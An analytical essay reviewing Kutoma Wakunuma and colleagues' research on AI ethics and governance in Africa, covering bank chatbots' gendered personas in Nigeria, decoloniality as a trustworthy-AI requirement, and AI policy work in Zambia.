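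The more serious problem is that the scores were not made with Africa in mind. Stahl and Eke expected the harms of bias and digital divides to outweigh the benefits, and they based this on how digital technology had developed "in western society". They also assumed that ChatGPT would be free to everyone, although they doubted that this would last. In much of Africa, the cost of data and the lack of electricity can keep people from using even a free service. A benefit that is very likely in Nottingham may be unlikely in rural Zambia, which would change its score. The benefit could also score higher there if the alternative to a chatbot is no advice at all.

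Stahl's later paper, *Locating the Ethics of ChatGPT* (2025), strengthens this objection. It argues that ethical issues arise from what a technology allows people to do, which depends on the system of people, organisations and technology around it. If he is right, scores for likelihood and severity from one continent do not automatically apply to another. Wakunuma and Eke could have asked African teachers, nurses and farmers to score the 93 issues again. Without a similar check, their list is best read as a set of research questions.

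### Rules for AI in Africa

Wakunuma and Eke's governance proposals depend little on the scores. They want African governments to require AI systems to be fair and transparent, and they recommend borrowing from the EU's AI Act, especially its requirement to test datasets for bias. They also want ethical guidelines for Africa based on Africans' own values and experience, since existing guidelines mostly reflect the views of developers in richer regions. They argue that citizens should be able to challenge AI systems used in public services and seek redress if those systems violate their privacy. For healthcare, Wakunuma and Eke want strict rules on patient records.

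The right to redress is the most practical of these ideas, because a government can attach it to any system it buys. Representative training data will be harder to get. Most of the companies that build the largest models are outside Africa, and the authors accept that a country's regulations don't apply outside its borders. A law also can't produce data in languages with little digitised text, and the authors don't say who would pay to collect it.

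Two of their aims also conflict somewhat. They want more African data in AI models, but they don't want Africa to become a "mere data provider" for foreign systems. If African institutions collect the data and hand it to foreign companies, the models may become less biased while most of the money is still made elsewhere. Avoiding this would take rules on who owns the data and who gets paid for it, which the paper does not provide.

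## Two books on African AI ethics and advice to lawmakers

Wakunuma's paper on generative AI came out between two books that argue more broadly that people in richer regions have written the rules of AI ethics without African values or knowledge. She edited *Responsible AI in Africa* (2023) with Eke and Akintoye, and Ogoh joined them for *Trustworthy AI* (2025). De Montfort University called the books "co-authored" in a news item, but other people wrote most of the chapters. Wakunuma co-wrote five chapters, including both introductions.

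### Who wrote the principles

The first book's editors use "responsible AI" to mean systems that obey the law and that the people who live with them also find ethically and culturally acceptable. In their introduction, Eke and colleagues start from a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and two co-authors of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, none of them written in Africa or for it. The reviewers found eleven recurring principles, such as transparency, fairness, privacy and solidarity, but also found that the guidelines differed on what each principle meant.

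The editors think this matters because culture shapes what people mean by a word like "privacy". If Africans don't help define such words, the AI systems they use will be built on other people's definitions. The editors call the omission an "epistemic injustice", a philosophers' term for unfairly discounting what someone knows because of who they are. The editors don't show how much ethics guidelines influence the systems that companies build, so the practical harm is less certain than the omission.

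Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, supports them in his foreword. He writes that academic discussions of AI ethics usually overlook Africa, probably because of Western stereotypes. But this was already changing when the book appeared. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher who also wrote the book's second chapter, chaired the group that drafted it.

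### Nigeria's female chatbots

Wakunuma's most concrete chapter is about chatbots in Nigerian banks. Borokini, Wakunuma and Akintoye looked for chatbots on the websites and social media accounts of the 22 commercial banks on the central bank's list. By December 2021 ten of the banks had launched one, though two had since dropped theirs. The researchers judged each bot's gender from its name, its avatar (the picture that represents it) and other clues, such as whether the bank called it "she".

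They count seven of the ten as female. Only three of these had clearly female names: Kiki, Ivy and Tamada. The other four had neutral names, such as Temi and Sami, but avatars with women's hair, make-up and clothes.

The count of female bots is not quite consistent. The authors' table lists Ecobank's bot, Rafiki, as neutral, which would make the total six. The text also puts United Bank for Africa among the banks with female bots, although its bot, Leo, is the only male one. The finding still holds, because the banks had dropped the other two neutral bots, and six or seven of the eight still running presented as women.

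Borokini and her co-authors worry that such bots teach customers to expect women to be polite, obliging and always available. First City Monument Bank introduced Temi with the promise "I'll always have time for you any time of the day". The authors link the designs to the people who make them. Women were 18% of Nigeria's software developers, according to an International Finance Corporation report they cite, and men held 80% of the executive directorships at the central bank and the five biggest banks.

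This explanation is plausible, but the authors interviewed no developers or customers, so they have no direct evidence of why the banks chose female bots or whether the bots changed how anyone treats women. They also use Leo to make two opposite points. They first treat Leo's reputation as the smartest banking chatbot in Nigeria as a sign that male bots may make women look less capable, but later welcome Leo as an example of a male bot doing well in a field that women dominate.

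They recommend guidelines for gender-equal chatbot design, more women in every department of a bank, and female bots in roles where there are few women. They ask whether banks need chatbots at all, and suggest that hiring and training staff might do more for customers. Unemployment in Nigeria had reached 33.3% by the end of 2020, and the number of people working in banks had fallen from 103,610 to 95,026 in a year. They also return to Jorge's licensing proposal from Wakunuma's 2013 essay.

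### A roadmap for the continent

Wakunuma wrote the book's second-to-last chapter with Eke and Schmidt Chintu, a Zambian-born mathematician and computer scientist. They first show how much AI was already in use in Africa. Their examples include a Ghanaian app that diagnoses diseases on black skin and a Kenyan company that uses satellite data to decide on loans to farmers. Local experts had developed many of the systems, but big technology companies from the Global North sponsored, influenced or controlled most of them.

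The authors fear that whoever owns the data and the algorithms will hold the power. They compare this to COVID-19 vaccines, where the companies that held the patents could decide who else was allowed to make them. Their roadmap has three steps:

- Africans decide what they want AI for, given their own needs, hopes and fears, and who should own the data and algorithms.
- They identify the values that AI systems should reflect, drawing on traditions such as Ubuntu and ujamaa, an East African idea of brotherhood.
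- Policymakers, companies, academics and citizens from different countries, languages, genders and backgrounds work out the details together.

They also want African governments and researchers to bring these interests and values to international negotiations on AI, and to offer more varied data. They cite a Ghanaian start-up that trained a facial recognition system on more diverse faces, and say the system identifies black people accurately, which many foreign systems fail to do.

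Choosing the values is the difficult part. One of the men Wakunuma interviewed in Zambia attributed husbands' suspicion of their wives' phone calls to culture. An AI system that respected this custom would be culturally sensitive but bad for women. The third step should help, since women would have a say, but the advice doesn't cover what should happen if the participants disagree. A government could follow all three steps and still not know which systems to allow.

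### Decoloniality as an eighth requirement

The second book takes its title from a European idea. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group published guidelines for trustworthy AI, with seven requirements:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. environmental and societal well-being
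7. accountability

In the book's last chapter, "Decoloniality as an Essential Trustworthy AI Requirement", Wakunuma (the first author), Ogoh, Akintoye and Eke propose adding decoloniality to the requirements for trustworthy AI. They compare a colony to a house that a stranger has occupied. Once decolonisation has got the stranger to leave, decoloniality is the work of repairing the damage, arranging the house to suit the people who live there, and making sure the stranger comes back only as a visitor.

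They find traces of the stranger throughout the AI industry. Companies in richer countries collect Africans' data, often without proper consent, and profit from it. A few corporations in the United States, Europe and China do most of the research and protect it with strict intellectual property rules. Poorly paid workers in countries such as Kenya label the data. The cobalt in the hardware may come from mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo that use child labour. The ethical standards for judging these practices also come from the Global North.

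The seven requirements already deal with some of these problems. Fairness covers a facial recognition system that makes more mistakes with dark skin, and privacy covers data taken without consent. The authors mostly add concerns about ownership and money. A company could build an accurate, transparent and unbiased system from Kenyan data, keep all the profit and leave Kenyans unable to build one themselves. This would probably not break any of the seven requirements.

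The authors put six questions to developers:

- Did they consider including local languages, beliefs and cultural values?
- Did they consider using local data, and do local people or institutions own and control the data they used?
- Did they employ local experts or, where there were none, help to train some?
- If they mine local resources for AI, do they share the profits fairly?
- Did the community have a voice in developing and deploying the system?
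- Do they pay local workers fairly?

The authors want regulators to draft AI rules with marginalised communities and to write decoloniality into the law, which they say neither UNESCO's recommendation nor the EU's AI Act does. They favour storing and processing a country's data inside that country. They also want protection for local inventors' intellectual property, money for local developers, and agreements with foreign partners that share the benefits.

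To check compliance, an assessor would look at how representative the data and the development team are, how far the community took part, how well the system fits the local culture, what it does for the local economy, and who controls the data. The authors suggest impact assessments, internal or independent audits, certification, and surveys of the people affected. They accept that this could become a "tick box" exercise but think it would still show what progress developers were making.

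The wording of the questions makes that risk worse. A developer who considered adding a local language and decided against it can truthfully answer yes to the first question. The question about mining applies to companies that mine, so most AI developers, who buy chips from someone else, could skip it. The authors set no pass mark and don't say who would issue the certificates. They say they are not offering a complete framework, but a regulator would need these details before refusing anyone a licence.

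The question about data could also produce odd results. The authors point out that African companies rely heavily on cloud storage from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a start-up in Lusaka might fail on data control because it has no affordable alternative. Local control doesn't always protect citizens either, since a government that spies on its opponents could more easily reach data held inside the country. In the 2023 book, Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma mention reports that Uganda's government had bought surveillance technology from Huawei for such spying.

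### Is there an African requirement?

In his foreword to the 2025 book, Stahl agrees that Africa's colonial history deserves attention, but he warns that what works in Cairo may fail in Lagos or Johannesburg, and what works for subsistence farmers may fail in a city. He therefore argues that researchers should justify the boundary they draw around "Africa".

The six questions largely avoid this objection because they cover local languages, data and experts but leave the answers open. Assessors in Cairo and rural Zambia could use the same questions and reach different conclusions. The argument for the requirement is more vulnerable to the objection because it relies on a contrast between communal and individualistic societies.

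A survey gives some support to both sides. Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, questioned 157 people who had grown up in 25 African countries and had a professional or educational interest in AI. Many said the communities they grew up in guided their values, and they tended to put communal relations above individual freedoms. But their views on individualism varied by country and by whether they had moved abroad. The respondents were not typical of Africans in general, as 90% had a university degree and most had links to workshops on trust and AI in Namibia and Ghana.

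Another objection applies to any list of requirements, including an African one. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) argue in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* that trust is a relationship between people, so nobody can design it into a machine and certify it. Communities come to trust developers who work with them honestly over a long period. A company that passes an audit may have done nothing to earn that trust, and people who have experienced discrimination or surveillance may be right to withhold it. The paper criticises the European framework, but an eighth requirement would have the same weakness.

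I think Wakunuma and her co-authors have a good reply, though they don't put it this way. Trust is different from trustworthiness, and although a regulator can't make people trust a company, it can check whether the company pays its data labellers fairly or lets local institutions control their data. Without enforceable rules, communities would have to depend on the goodwill of much more powerful companies. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell also arrive at four principles, including respect for others and integrity, and want developers to build them into existing methods. The two approaches are compatible if the requirement is a minimum and the relationship still has to be built.

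### Advising parliamentarians

In 2024 Wakunuma spoke about AI governance and ethics at the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's human rights body. That November she held the first in a series of AI workshops with members of the Zambian parliament. The International Science Partnerships Fund, a UK government scheme, paid for the series. In February 2025 De Montfort University reported that the last workshop would take place in March, but it is unclear whether it did.

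Her advice to policymakers is simpler than the decoloniality chapter. She says they should make sure that the AI systems they bring in suit their country's problems and respect people's privacy. She also says developers should understand what a system may do to a community as well as how it works. This is sensible, but the six questions would be more helpful to a minister choosing between two suppliers.

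Wakunuma said the workshops showed "varying levels of understanding of AI" and an urgent need for education. She also reported calls for closer contact between the groups involved in AI policy. She hoped the work would promote "social good" once AI became mainstream in Zambia. The university's article mentions no law, policy or purchase that changed as a result.

The article mainly reported that Wakunuma had been named to the "Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" list, compiled by Women in AI Ethics, a non-profit that promotes women in the field. She ranked the honour among her top five achievements. It shows that people in her field know her work, but not that it has influenced policy.

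### Zambia in 2026

Zambia's parliament has since described an AI training programme of its own. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026), a parliamentary committee had recommended that the National Assembly use AI in its work, and the ICT department began by surveying members and staff. Knowledge was uneven, as Wakunuma had found. Some 59% of respondents said they understood the ethical issues and 47% the privacy concerns, while 92% wanted continuous training.

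A two-day workshop followed, with separate material for members, administrators and IT staff. The Inter-Parliamentary Union credits it to the National Assembly, the University of Pretoria and Zambia's National Institute of Public Administration, so its resemblance to Wakunuma's project does not prove that hers led to it. The assembly's ICT director, Mwaula Solopi, also pointed out that even if a country keeps its data within its borders, an employee can still upload it to a public AI tool, which matters for Wakunuma's ideas about data sovereignty.

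Outside parliament, the police have gone further with AI than the courts. AI Atlas' *AI use in Zambia's criminal justice system* (2026) describes a "Safe City" surveillance system that reportedly recognises faces and licence plates, with no specialised independent body to oversee its use of AI. Courts and prosecutors reported no current use, although a partnership announced in October 2025 is meant to bring AI to the courts. Zambian law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, but this offers little protection when a camera identifies someone and a police officer then makes the decision.

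In August 2026 Zambia and China opened talks on closer cooperation in AI, covering infrastructure, skills and applications designed for local needs. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China* that Zambian officials set conditions to protect the country's sovereignty. The questions in Wakunuma's chapter would suit the negotiations well. Zambia could ask who will own the data, whether Zambians will learn to build and maintain the systems, and where the profits will go. There is no evidence that the officials took their conditions from her work.
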